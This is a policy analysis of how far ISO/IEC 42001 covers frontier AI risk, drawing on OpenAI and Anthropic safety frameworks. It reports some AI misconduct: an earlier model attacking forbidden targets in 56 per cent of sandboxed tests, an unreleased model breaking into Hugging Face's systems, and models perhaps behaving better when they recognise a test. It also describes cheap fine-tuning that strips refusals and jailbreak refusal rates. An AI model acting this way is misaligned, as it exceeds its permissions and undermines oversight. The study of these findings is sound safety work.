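An open-weight developer could probably exclude the control on logs by explaining in its Statement of Applicability that it does not operate the model. The explanation would be honest, and an auditor would have little reason to object, since the guidance on logging concerns systems that the organisation deploys. Oddly, a developer that publishes its weights can end up with a shorter list of controls than a competitor that keeps its weights private, because it has less control over its model.

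Most of the requirements that still apply to released weights have to be met before release. The risk and impact assessments apply in full, as do the controls on training data. Another control requires the developer to document a deployment plan and ensure that appropriate requirements are met before deployment, and Annex B notes that an organisation can deploy a model separately from its software. After release, the developer still has to provide documentation and a channel for reports of harm. A researcher who finds a dangerous modified copy can use that channel to tell the developer. The developer can then warn people and design the next model differently, although it cannot do anything about the copy.

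The developer of a closed model is in much the same position if someone steals the weights. Annex B lists "model stealing" among the security threats that an organisation should identify.

Little in the standard's text supports a developer's argument that a model altered by somebody else is no longer its AI system, and that whoever altered it is responsible for the consequences. Clause 6.1.4 covers consequences that can result from "the development, provision or use of AI systems", and publishing weights is a way of providing a system. Such alterations are also foreseeable, since Casper and colleagues report that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards.

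### How well safeguards survive modification

The usual safeguard inside a model is training it to refuse harmful requests. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) measured how well such refusals survive when somebody modifies the model. It tested 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion parameters, including five versions of a Llama model that other researchers had hardened against tampering. It applied nine kinds of modification to each model, with 40 settings for each kind.

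They scored the modified models' answers to harmful requests from 0 to 1. A high score means the model complied and gave a specific, convincing answer. To exclude models that the changes had broken, they considered only modifications that lowered a model's score on a general test of knowledge and reasoning by no more than a tenth. All 21 models scored above 0.74 in the worst case, which was the modification that gave each model its highest score for harmful answers.

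The experiment is fairly strong evidence that the refusals did not hold, because the hardened versions failed too. It does not show that the models could give an attacker much real help, because they are small and a convincing answer may still be wrong.

Casper and colleagues reached a similar view from earlier research. Inventors of defences often report that a model withstood fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of examples, but when other researchers test the same kinds of defence, the best last for several hundred training steps. Even if a defence lasted for thousands of steps, an attacker might need only minutes of computing and tens of dollars to overcome it, though they would also need suitable training data.

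A developer can instead try to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model by removing it from the training data. This looks more durable when the developer removes a whole area of science than when it removes a behaviour such as rudeness. In one experiment that Casper and colleagues describe, the filtering took less than one per cent of the computing needed for training. The resulting model knew little about biological threats, but it could still answer questions about them when given a textbook or a scientific paper. Filtering may not hinder the stranger who wants to break into a network at all. Knowledge of how to attack computers overlaps so much with knowledge of how to defend them that researchers do not yet know whether a developer can remove one and keep the other.

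### Testing for the worst case before release

If refusals can be removed so easily, testing a model as released is a poor guide to what people will do with it. OpenAI accepted this when it prepared its own open-weight models, writing in its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) that a rigorous assessment should include a reasonable range of the ways a malicious party could feasibly modify the model. That range would work quite well as a definition of foreseeable misuse for open weights.

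Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) describe OpenAI's test in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*. They assumed an attacker who had technical skill, good equipment for training models and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but who could not build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as this attacker, they trained gpt-oss-120b further until it refused almost no unsafe requests. They also trained it to be as capable as possible in biology, where it could use a web browser, and in hacking, using exercises from security competitions.

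They compared the results with those of o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had rated below its "High" level. In biology, a model reaches that level if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. On OpenAI's biology tests, the modified gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one test and did worse on the others. It also did worse than o3 overall at hacking.

SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, ran four further tests. The modified model scored about the same as o3 and roughly three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1, whose weights anyone could already download, when R1 also had a browser. Wallace and colleagues concluded that the release might slightly increase the biological capabilities available to the public. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and agreed that the model had not reached High in either field, and OpenAI published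 the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not give the rival open-weight models the same hostile training, so they probably underestimated what people could already do with those models and overstated what gpt-oss added. A more serious weakness is that OpenAI's own staff did most of the work and measured the result against a level that OpenAI had defined. The result will also become less reliable over time, because people will still have copies of gpt-oss when training methods are better and computing is cheaper, and a budget that only a well-funded attacker has today may by then be within reach of many others. Clause 8.2 would oblige a certified developer to repeat its risk assessment at intervals, but if the assessed risk rose, the developer could no longer withdraw the model.

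Few developers reported anything comparable in 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten widely downloaded families of language models released between January and October of that year. The developers of six described some selection of training data for safety, if only in a sentence or two. Only OpenAI's gpt-oss had reported tests of a modified model. None of the developers mentioned giving a limited group access before everyone else, which would have given them a chance to discover misuse while they could still change their release plans.

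Developers may have run the test without reporting it. Still, one of the other nine families was IBM's Granite 3.3, and IBM holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for Granite, so a developer can evidently hold the certificate without publishing a test of this kind. More recently, Meta said it had assessed Muse Glimmer before release under its own safety framework for open-weight models, according to The Indian Express, which did not give any results.

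### The duty to add controls

Defenders of the standard can answer much of this by pointing to clause 6.1.3, which requires a developer to add whatever controls its chosen risk treatment needs, even if Annex A lacks them. A developer that decides to reduce the risk of cyberattacks must therefore work out which controls would do so, such as monitoring accounts, filtering data or not releasing the weights.

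This answer is stronger for open weights than it first appears, because clause 8.3 requires the developer to verify that its treatment is effective. Suppose a developer names refusal training as its treatment for the misuse of a released model. An auditor who knows the work of Hossain and colleagues can ask for evidence that the model still refuses after fine-tuning. If the developer has tested only the unmodified model, it has not verified the treatment against the misuse it was supposed to prevent, and the auditor has good grounds for recording a nonconformity. The standard could therefore lead a developer to run something like OpenAI's test, even though it does not mention one.

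The developer still has ways around this. It could treat the risk with information, as Annex B permits for customers, by publishing a notice that forbids cyberattacks. It would then have to verify that the notice works, and might find that it doesn't. Accepting the risk is simpler, because it takes only the designated manager's approval. If the model runs on the developer's own computers, a manager who accepted too much risk can add restrictions later. Once the weights are published, the manager cannot reverse the decision, yet clause 6.1.3 requires no more evidence and no more senior approval for accepting the risk in that case.

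## What does the standard put in place of capability thresholds and behavioural tests?

A manager who accepts a risk under clause 6.1.3 compares it with criteria the company has written. Frontier developers have tried to narrow that manager's choice with the capability thresholds in their safety frameworks. A threshold matters most when a model reaches it, because by then the company has spent heavily on the model and customers are waiting. OpenAI faced that situation in August 2026 as it prepared to release GPT-6 Astra.

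### OpenAI's Critical level and GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets two levels of dangerous capability, High and Critical, in each of three fields: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI that improves AI. A model reaches Critical in cybersecurity if it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws (zero-days) "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target given only a general goal.

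If a model reaches the High threshold, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it reaches Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and must halt development until it has specified them.

OpenAI's automated tests have "indicative thresholds", which are scores chosen beforehand to suggest that a model may have reached one of these levels. A score alone does not determine the level, and experts can then investigate further. As with gpt-oss, the testers use a version of the model that rarely refuses and give it the best tools available. The company's Safety Advisory Group weighs the evidence and makes a recommendation to OpenAI's leadership, which decides. A board committee oversees the decision.

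OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra, a conclusion it had reached only the night before. It paused internal work with Astra that did not meet stricter security rules and began to monitor every task in which the model acted on its own.

The main evidence appeared on 1 September in OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026). Experts had set Astra to work on a hardened web browser and a hardened operating system. It found previously unknown flaws in the browser and combined them into an attack that ran commands on the host computer when the browser opened a prepared file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control. OpenAI concluded that Astra met the Critical threshold, the first of its models to do so. A browser and an operating system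 are arguably fewer than "many" critical systems, so OpenAI seems to have chosen the more cautious reading of the threshold.

OpenAI restricted Astra's most advanced cybersecurity functions to a small group of testers. It also added monitoring that can interrupt a user's task and warned that this might stop legitimate work, including work unrelated to cybersecurity, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

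The threshold does not explain everything OpenAI did that summer. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), dated 18 August, OpenAI reported a two-week pause in reinforcement learning, a stage of training in which a model learns from rewards, on its latest models intended for release. It kept its largest planned run on hold until 28 August. But it was also responding to an incident in which another unreleased model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and it later described the two-week pause as a response to that incident. The threshold led more directly to the monitoring of all Astra's work with tools, which OpenAI introduced once it had decided that the model might be Critical. OpenAI estimates that its monitoring uses roughly a fifth as much computing as the work it monitors.

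None of the three announcements describes a complete halt to Astra's development. Some training and testing continued under the stricter rules. OpenAI could reply that the framework requires a halt only until the company has specified the safeguards, and that it was doing so as development continued. OpenAI also promised in the framework to update it before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August the revision was still only planned.

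OpenAI also tested how Astra tends to behave, as distinct from what it is able to do. It gave the model extremely hard hacking exercises and placed tempting targets in the surrounding security systems, which the model had no permission to attack. GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, went for those targets in 56 per cent of the tests, while OpenAI reports that Astra never did. (A model that recognises a test may behave better in it than elsewhere, so a score of zero needs some caution.)

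OpenAI published its rule in April 2025, well before it had the model, so outsiders can dispute how faithfully the company followed it.

### What the clauses require instead

Under the standard, a certified developer has its own risk criteria in place of a capability threshold such as OpenAI's Critical level. A note to clause 6.1.1 in the Bureau of Indian Standards edition leaves it to the organisation to adopt a view of risk that suits its context. Under Annex B's guidance, the AI policy should reflect how much risk the organisation is willing to take.

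OpenAI's Critical level would qualify as a risk criterion, but a developer with much vaguer criteria can also conform to the standard. Clause 6.1.1 does not require a developer to publish its criteria or to settle them before it sees the test results. A developer that disliked a result could therefore change its limit, as long as it did so "in a planned manner", as clause 6.3 requires, though an auditor would probably ask about the timing.

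Clause 6.1.2 then requires the developer to assess how serious each risk's consequences would be and, "where applicable", how likely they are. OpenAI assigns a level first and considers likelihood later, when it judges whether the safeguards are good enough. Astra reached Critical because of what it could do, regardless of how many people might want to use it that way. A certified developer may work in the same order, or it may let a low estimate of likelihood decide the whole assessment, even though that estimate is largely opinion for an attack that nobody has yet carried out with such a model.

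Clause 6.1.3 allows anyone in "designated management" to approve the remaining risk. It does not specify a rank or require independence from the team that will sell the model. OpenAI's leadership also makes the final decision under the company's own framework, but it has to hear from the Safety Advisory Group first.

Clause 9.1 also lets the developer choose what to measure, and clause 6.2 requires its objectives to be measurable only "if practicable". A developer could choose to count customer complaints and wrong answers. An auditor who thought it should measure how much its model helps with cyberattacks would have to find that requirement in the developer's own objectives or risk assessment.

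A bad result also has milder consequences. If a control doesn't work as intended, clause 8.1 requires the developer to consider corrective action. If a risk treatment isn't effective, clause 8.3 requires the developer to review it and update the treatment plan. Neither clause requires the developer to stop work in the meantime.

### Annex B on testing

Control A.6.2.4 covers verification and validation. In engineering, verification usually means checking that a system meets its specification, and validation means checking that it does what people need it to do. The control lets the organisation choose the measures, so a reader looking for a required test has to turn to the guidance in Annex B.

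The guidance on this control does not name a test either. It suggests that the organisation choose testing methods, test data and release criteria, set acceptable error rates, and check that people can interpret the system's outputs. It gives blurred images and background noise as examples of conditions that might excuse a poor result. A note refers to a technical report, ISO/IEC TR 24029-1, for more on the robustness of neural networks, which roughly means whether they perform as well on new data as on their training data.

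Annex B comes closest to a specific measure in its guidance on monitoring, where it mentions the F1 score as an example. The score combines precision, the share of flagged items that deserved it, with recall, the share of deserving items that the system flagged:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Suppose 80 spam messages arrive and a filter stops 50 messages, 40 of them spam. Its precision is 0.8, its recall is 0.5, and its F1 score is about 0.62. The F1 score works for any system that sorts things into two groups, so a frontier developer could use it to check a filter for dangerous requests. It does not apply to finding an unknown flaw in a browser, because that is not a sorting task.

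The annex also recommends that performance assessments resemble actual operation and use "as closely as possible". That is good advice for a hospital choosing software to read scans, but OpenAI's testers deliberately depart from it when they remove the model's refusals. When OpenAI tested attempts to trick its models into giving forbidden cyber help, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. A developer that tested only the model its customers would see might stop at such a figure and learn that refusals had improved, but almost nothing about what the model could do for people who got past them.

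The same guidance also advises organisations to consider how well people manage without AI when setting performance criteria, which is more useful for frontier models. Tests of biological risk depend on this comparison because the danger lies in the model's uplift, meaning how much more someone can achieve with it than without it. OpenAI uses the tools available in 2021 as its baseline for the High level in biology. The advice in Annex B was probably meant for checking whether software does a job better than the clerk it replaces, but a developer could build an uplift test on it.

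If a system fails the developer's own criteria, the guidance says that the developer should reconsider or manage the deficiencies in the system's intended use and performance requirements. Read generously, this lets the developer relax the requirement. The deployment control, A.6.2.5, is firmer, because an auditor who found that a developer had ignored a capability threshold in its own release requirements could record a nonconformity.

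### Two developers with the same model

Two hypothetical developers, Alder and Birch, have trained identical models and have the same evidence about them. In a trial, 80 volunteers with basic training in biology attempted harmless laboratory tasks that resemble steps in producing a known pathogen. Four of the 40 who had only a search engine succeeded, compared with 14 of the 40 who also had the model. Neither developer disputes the result, and no law or contract sets a limit for them.

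Alder's risk criteria forbid releasing any model that clearly raises novices' success rate in such a trial, however unlikely an attack may be. Birch, using a method that many companies would recognise, scores the consequence and likelihood of each risk from 1 to 5, multiplies the two numbers, and treats any result above 12 as unacceptable.

Both companies carry out the impact assessment under clause 6.1.4, record that somebody could misuse the model to kill a great many people, and take that finding into their risk assessment. Alder decides that it cannot usefully estimate likelihood, leaves it out as not applicable, and finds the risk unacceptable. Birch gives the consequence a 5. It gives the likelihood a 1 because very few people want to make a pathogen and fewer still have a laboratory. The resulting score of 5 is well within the acceptable range.

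On Birch's scale, a risk with the worst possible consequence scores 5 if its likelihood is 1 and 10 if its likelihood is 2. Birch's criteria can therefore never forbid a catastrophe that the company considers unlikely, however many people it would kill.

Under clause 6.1.3, Alder decides to withhold the model until it has safeguards that novices cannot get around, and adds controls for biological testing to its Statement of Applicability. Birch adds no such controls because its risk assessment showed no need for them. Birch's head of product, designated for the purpose, approves the plan and accepts the remaining risk, and Birch then releases the model.

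Afterwards, Alder repeats the trial with each new model and makes the result one of its release requirements, whereas Birch measures the accuracy of answers to customers' questions, and its model passes. Each company's internal auditors confirm that staff followed the company's own rules. Both companies can then obtain ISO/IEC 42001 certification.

Birch may be acting in good faith. A sensible person might give the same reasons for expecting few attacks, and researchers may do a lot of good with its model while Alder's goes unused. But an auditor who thinks Birch has made a terrible decision needs to cite a clause that the decision breaches.

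The auditor's best target is probably Birch's likelihood score of 1. Clause 6.1.2 refers to "realistic" likelihood and requires a process that can produce consistent results. Suppose Birch gave last year's weaker model a 3 for likelihood, which brought its total score to 15 and kept it from release, and has learned nothing since that would make an attack less likely. The auditor can then object that the process is inconsistent. If Birch cannot defend the 1 and returns to 3, it cannot release the model under its own criteria. The objection could therefore change what happens to the model, but only because of the previous year's assessment. If Birch had never assessed such a model, the auditor could still ask for the reasoning behind the 1, but a careful memorandum might be enough.

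The auditor could also object if Birch's criteria failed to separate acceptable from unacceptable risk. A rule that Birch accepts any risk "justified by the benefits", with no method for weighing them, would allow any result and would hardly meet clause 6.1.1. Birch's scale does meet the clause because it sets a limit of 12, even if catastrophic risks can score below it.

Missing or late paperwork is easier to prove. If Birch has no record of the approval, or the head of product signed a week after the release, the auditor has a clear nonconformity. Birch would have to find the cause and fix the procedure so that the head of product signs before the next release.

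Clause 6.1.2 also requires the risk assessment process to align with the AI policy. If Birch's policy promised never to make mass killing easier, the auditor could point out that the company's risk scale permits it. Birch would have to resolve the conflict, but could do so by rewriting the promise.

A bolder auditor might appeal to common practice, which the standard accepts as a source of requirements. If most frontier developers withheld such models, the auditor could say that the public expects the same of Birch. But clause 4.2 lets Birch decide which requirements of interested parties its management system will address. I doubt many auditors would put a certificate at risk over this argument.

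### Whether the standard should set a limit

One good reason not to write capability limits into an international standard is that they may need frequent revision. OpenAI first published its framework in December 2023, the same month as ISO/IEC 42001. By April 2025 it had dropped persuasion from the framework, moved nuclear weapons to a list of topics for further research, and split its model autonomy category into several parts. In August 2026 it was rewriting the framework again, and Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) noted that most of the document still dated from 2023. A company can revise its own framework whenever its leadership agrees. If the ISO and IEC subcommittee had copied OpenAI's original categories into an annex, certified developers would still be working from them.

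Test scores go out of date even faster than categories. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, which measures whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, so the test can no longer distinguish it from a stronger model. OpenAI also worried that Astra might have seen the answers during training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had become public more recently. All were in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test, and it also found and used two previously unknown flaws. A standard that set a maximum ExploitBench score would have needed an amendment within weeks. The bicycle helmet standard's limit on deceleration lasts longer because human heads change little from year to year.

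This is a strong argument against fixed scores but a weaker one against limits in general. OpenAI replaced the test but kept the capability level. The two conditions it applied to Astra in September 2026 were essentially those it had published in April 2025, and they still described a capability worth worrying about. A standard could likewise describe the dangerous capability in words and leave the choice of test to people who can update it. People can disagree about the wording, such as how many critical systems count as "many", but a description doesn't saturate as a test does.

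ISO/IEC 42001 could include a limit on help with biological weapons that applied only to organisations training general-purpose models. Annex B already has advice that applies only where a system continues to learn during use. A conditional limit would answer another defence of the present text, which is that the standard has to serve everyone. Annex D lists health, defence, transport, finance, employment and energy as examples of sectors where organisations might use it, and the limit would be irrelevant to a firm that ranks job applicants. That firm would need at most one sentence in its Statement of Applicability to explain that the limit did not apply.

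The case for a common minimum rests mainly on competition. Alder loses sales to Birch while it withholds its model, and its managers know they could change the criteria at any time. OpenAI's framework allows for this pressure. If another developer releases a model with High or Critical capability without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower the safeguards it requires of itself. It must publicly acknowledge the change, judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and remain more protective than the other developer. The limit a company sets for itself therefore still depends partly on what its least careful competitor does.

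According to the Ukrainian news report *OpenAI готова відмовитися від надрозуму, якщо людство не зможе його контролювати* (РБК-Україна), OpenAI called on leading developers at the end of November 2026 to adopt shared capability thresholds and to show that their safeguards are adequate before they pass each one, so that careful companies do not suffer commercially. The proposal would also bind OpenAI's rivals, so its details should be examined closely, but that does not make the argument about competition wrong.

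The same report describes OpenAI's interest in perplexity as a common measure. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. It might stay useful as a rough measure of general ability for longer than a set of exam questions. But it would not show whether a model can help somebody make a pathogen, and OpenAI acknowledges that measures of intelligence alone do not guarantee that people can control a system.

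A minimum expressed in words would constrain Birch, though it would still leave room to argue. Suppose the standard required developers to withhold any model that gives novices meaningful help with known biological threats until its safeguards were adequate. Birch could claim that ten extra successes among forty volunteers are not meaningful, but it would have to persuade an auditor under a criterion it had not written. It also could no longer justify release by citing its low estimate of likelihood.

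## How much of a frontier safety framework fits into the clauses?

Because no common minimum exists, a frontier developer's limits still come mostly from its own safety framework. A certified developer has two sets of rules for the same risks, its own framework and the ISO/IEC 42001 clauses its auditors check. If the two overlap a lot, an audit already covers much of the framework, but if they overlap little, a developer could neglect its framework and still keep its certificate.

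### What the frameworks now contain

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has four capability thresholds. The first covers AI that can help people with basic technical training make known chemical or biological weapons, and the second covers AI that can stand in for the rare experts a well-funded team would need to invent new ones. The third covers AI systems that people rely on so heavily, and give so much access, that the systems could plausibly carry out serious sabotage. The fourth covers AI that automates or greatly speeds up research, including research on AI. The policy has no separate threshold for cyberattacks, which are one of the three fields in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework.

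For each threshold, Anthropic sets out what it plans to do and what it thinks every frontier developer should do. It commits only to its own plans. It also publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that assesses the risk remaining after its safeguards and explains whether the benefits justify that risk.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, explains how the company's practices align with new laws in California and the EU. In it, OpenAI still calls its earlier Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach. It also names ISO 42001 among the standards that inform how it reduces risk, which is a looser relationship than conforming to the standard.

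Google DeepMind calls its policy the Frontier Safety Framework. *Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) describes version 2.0, which the company may have revised since.

The table compares these frameworks with the standard. "Full" means a certified developer must already have something equivalent, assuming it has adopted the relevant Annex A controls. "Partial" means the standard requires something on the subject, but less than the frameworks do. "None" means no clause or control covers the subject, even if Annex B mentions it.

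| Framework element | What the developers do | Nearest clause or control | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| List of severe risks | All three name the risks they test for, such as help with biological weapons | 6.1.2 (risk assessment); 6.1.4 and A.5.5 (impact assessment) | Partial: a process for finding risks, but no list |
| Evaluation triggers | Anthropic reports at set intervals and after big gains in capability; OpenAI tests during development and before release | 8.2 (repeated risk assessment) | Partial: a new assessment, but not necessarily a test of the model |
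| Safeguards | Filters, access controls and monitoring, tied to levels of capability | 6.1.3 and 8.3 (risk treatment) | Partial: the developer chooses the safeguards and verifies them |
| Protection of model weights | OpenAI lists encryption, monitoring and approval by several people | No control; a mention of model stealing in Annex B | None |
| Decision roles | Named officers or committees, with some oversight by the board | 5.3 (roles); 6.1.3 (approval by designated management) | Partial: no oversight body |
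| Outside testing | Anthropic has some Risk Reports reviewed; OpenAI uses some third-party evaluations | No control; advice in Annex B to consult experts where necessary | None |
| Publication | Summaries of tests, risks and safeguards, with some redactions | 5.2 (policy available "as appropriate"); 7.4 (communication) | Partial: the developer decides what outsiders see |
| Incident reporting | OpenAI has a plan for detecting, investigating and reporting incidents | A.8.3 to A.8.5 (reports from outsiders, notices to users, reporting duties) | Partial: no set list of serious incidents |
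| Revision of the policy | Anthropic's board approves changes, and the company keeps a public log | 6.3 (planned changes); 9.3 (management review); A.2.4 (policy review) | Full, apart from the public log |

### The less obvious rows

The standard sometimes covers a broader range of risks than the frameworks do. OpenAI tracks a danger under its Preparedness Framework only if the danger is plausible, measurable, severe, new compared with what people could do with the tools of 2021, and either immediate or impossible to remedy. "Severe" means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. OpenAI dropped persuasion in 2025 on the grounds that the category did not fit these criteria. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Preparedness Framework 2.0*, found this argument unconvincing.

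OpenAI returned to the subject in May 2026, under the name "harmful manipulation", in the document it wrote to meet legal requirements. That document sets a lower threshold for serious harm, at more than 50 deaths or a billion dollars of losses in a single incident. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation exploratory and expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand.

ISO/IEC 42001 would also have let OpenAI drop persuasion from its framework. But a certified developer must still assess effects on society, and Annex B gives election interference as an example. Harms don't have to cause a minimum number of deaths to be included in this impact assessment, so it can cover those too small or gradual for a frontier framework.

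Clause 8.2 seems to match the evaluation triggers well, since a significant change calls for a new risk assessment. Anthropic promises an extra analysis when it releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of finding that a model used only inside the company poses significantly greater risks of sabotage or automated research. In both cases the developer judges what is significant. But a frontier framework calls for the developer to test the model, whereas under clause 8.2 the developer might only update a spreadsheet.

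A developer can make up for the missing control on model weights by also getting certified to ISO/IEC 27001, the information-security standard. OpenAI runs a security programme aligned with that standard and lists weights among the assets it protects. In October 2024, Anthropic also described plans for a risk council that would follow ISO/IEC 27001, and for temporary access to weights that another employee would have to approve (Anthropic, 2026). But under ISO/IEC 27001, too, the developer decides which attackers to defend against.

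That decision is one of the harder parts of a frontier framework. For models that could help invent new biological weapons, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security roughly equal to SL4, a level the research institute RAND defined for protection against very capable attackers. In its own plan for such models, Anthropic promises protections at least as strong as those it already has, but does not name SL4.

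Outside testing is rated "none" because a certification audit has a different purpose. Anthropic requires reviewers of its Risk Reports to have significant experience with tests for dangerous capabilities and to know how such tests can mislead. Certification auditors don't need this background. Anthropic's reviewers may not have a financial interest in the company, and their income should not depend entirely on Anthropic and similar companies. They receive a nearly complete copy of the report, and Anthropic asks them to publish their comments within 30 days.

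Anthropic must arrange such a review in only two situations, though. One is when a model has crossed the automated-research threshold and the public version of its Risk Report leaves out information that a safety researcher would need. The other is when the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, requests one. So a frontier developer could go a long time without an outside review under either set of rules.

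ISO/IEC 42001 defines a "governing body", such as a board of directors, but clauses 4 to 10 give duties to top management and none to the governing body. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who runs the policy, approve each Risk Report. If they want to go ahead largely because other developers' models pose similar dangers, the board and the trust must also approve the report. The standard has no equivalent of this second approval, which applies when commercial pressure is likely to be strongest.

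### What the standard requires and frameworks leave vague

ISO/IEC 42001 looks better when the comparison is reversed, because frontier frameworks concentrate on models and contain much less about the organisation that has to carry out their commitments.

Clause 7.1 requires a developer to provide the resources its management system needs. Ziosi and colleagues found that most frameworks were ambiguous about resources or did not address them. Anthropic's policy does make the Responsible Scaling Officer oversee whether the policy has enough resources. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. The company later extended the interval to six months because it concluded that the schedule pushed teams to test often when they should have been improving the tests. An auditor working from clause 7.1 could have asked whether hiring more testers would have made the extension unnecessary.

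Competence is a similar case. Under clause 7.2, a developer must work out what skills its staff need, ensure that they have them, and keep evidence of this. Anthropic's policy sets detailed requirements for outside reviewers, but describes the people who write its Risk Reports only as "internal subject matter experts". They may be highly competent, but the policy does not specify how Anthropic checks this.

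Clause 9.2 requires internal audits with defined criteria and scope, by people who can be objective. Anthropic promises a regular internal review but does not describe its method. It also promises a third-party review, roughly once a year, of whether it followed its main procedures. Anthropic says this review covers "procedural compliance, not substantive outcomes", and much ISO auditing is limited in the same way. One firm could probably do the third-party review and an ISO audit in the same visit.

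Under clause 9.3, top management must review the whole system at planned intervals, looking at audit results, past failures and changes outside the company, and must record its decisions. Anthropic's Risk Reports do part of this. Each must cover changes in safeguards since the last report, missed safety goals, and decisions made in the meantime to use in-scope models internally. The standard also requires a look at trends, so if the same team misses its deadline three times, the review should cover that even if each delay was harmless.

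The standard is also more thorough about correcting failures. OpenAI promises to find the root cause of an AI safety incident and work on longer-term solutions, with a retrospective "if needed". Its section on incidents does not mention the other steps in clause 10.2, which are looking for the same fault elsewhere and checking whether the remedy worked.

Anthropic's experience in its first year shows how the clause might apply. In October 2024 Anthropic reported four cases in which it had not met the full letter of its policy:

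- It finished a round of evaluations three days late.
- It replaced the placeholder tasks in its test of autonomy without updating the policy, which an ambiguous passage could be read as requiring.
- Some tests lacked basic techniques for getting the best out of a model, such as prompting it to reason step by step.
- Tests in one field were not designed to show the safety margin that the policy called for.

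Anthropic judged that the risk was minimal in every case. It began to track the missing techniques systematically. For the other three failures, the remedy was at least partly to change or clarify the policy, and one of the two lessons Anthropic drew was that its policies needed more flexibility. Clause 10.2 allows a company to correct a failure by changing the rule, since a bad rule can be the cause. An auditor would still want evidence that Anthropic had first looked for other causes, such as a staff shortage. Anthropic published these failures, but an organisation that followed only the standard could have shown them to its auditor and nobody else.

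Reporting of concerns is the one area where the usual criticism of frameworks does not apply to Anthropic. Annex B recommends that staff be able to report confidentially or anonymously, to qualified people with the power to investigate, without fear of reprisals. Anthropic offers anonymous reporting and a choice of recipients, including an executive who does not report to the Responsible Scaling Officer. If the report is about that officer, at least one recipient must be a board member. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop people from raising safety concerns. The standard's control A.3.3 covers any concern about the organisation's role with an AI system, while Anthropic's channel is for breaches of its policy.

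A company may have practices that its published safety framework leaves out. According to OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, OpenAI classifies AI risks in a company-wide risk framework that draws on its preparedness work and is aligned with ISO/IEC 27001 and guidance from NIST, the American standards agency. Training records and internal audits may well belong in that company-wide framework. A certification auditor must look for them, which outsiders can't do by reading the published framework.

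### The Oxford comparison

Ziosi and colleagues made a more detailed comparison with other standards in an October 2025 memo led by the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. They chose the frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Google DeepMind and Meta because these were among the longest established. They compared these frameworks with ISO 31000, a general risk management standard, and ISO/IEC 23894, which applies it to AI. They also drew on related documents, including the risk standard for medical devices.

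The memo follows the usual stages of risk management, from assigning responsibilities and setting criteria to choosing safeguards. At each stage, the researchers noted what the frameworks had that the standards lacked, and vice versa. They compared only the texts and did not score the companies or observe their work. They acknowledge more than once that companies may do things internally that their frameworks leave out.

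Ziosi and colleagues found that the frameworks' thresholds describe dangerous capabilities but rarely connect them to the severity and likelihood of harm. Aviation, by contrast, limits catastrophic failures to fewer than one per billion flight hours, or about 114,000 years of flying for a single aircraft. Nobody has such failure data for AI-assisted pandemics, so it is hard to blame developers for not giving a number. A stronger criticism is that readers can't tell whether a developer's top level for biology and its top level for automated research stand for the same amount of risk.

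The frameworks also tend to start from a fixed list of risks, whereas the standards describe a procedure for finding them. Several companies call their assessment "holistic" without explaining what that involves, and few discuss the limits of their knowledge. Meta did better than most because it held workshops with outside experts and used scenarios of how different attackers might use a model.

Residual risk is the risk that remains after a developer has applied its safeguards. Meta assessed it before deciding whether to release a model, and Microsoft asked whether a model's benefits outweighed it. The researchers recommended that future standards for frontier AI include an explicit procedure for assessing residual risk.

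Part of that finding is now out of date. Anthropic's Risk Reports have to cover the remaining risk for each danger, and OpenAI now considers the scale and probability of harm when it decides whether to accept the remaining risk. OpenAI also records the foreseeable conditions under which its reasons for accepting a risk might no longer hold, but it still does not define an acceptable level of risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* makes a related criticism, that the 2025 framework was not much of a commitment because its sections on safeguards generally gave no level of assurance.

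Ziosi and colleagues' memo leaves out ISO/IEC 42001 because the standard covers how an organisation runs its processes as a whole, and risk management is only one part of that. Extending their findings to the standard therefore requires an argument, which is stronger for some findings than for others.

The fit is strongest for residual risk, since clause 6.1.3 requires a manager to accept that risk explicitly. It is weaker for thresholds, because the notes in ISO/IEC 42001 that refer readers to ISO/IEC 23894 are not requirements, and clause 6.1.2 requires an estimate of likelihood only where applicable. For identifying risks, ISO 31000 lists many things to consider, such as sources of risk and the reliability of information, while clause 6.1.2 requires the organisation to identify risks that affect its AI objectives and leaves the rest to the impact assessment. The researchers noted that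 the general risk standards do not explicitly address the reporting of serious incidents, but this finding does not carry over to ISO/IEC 42001, which has a control on telling users about incidents.

### Anthropic's pledge to pause

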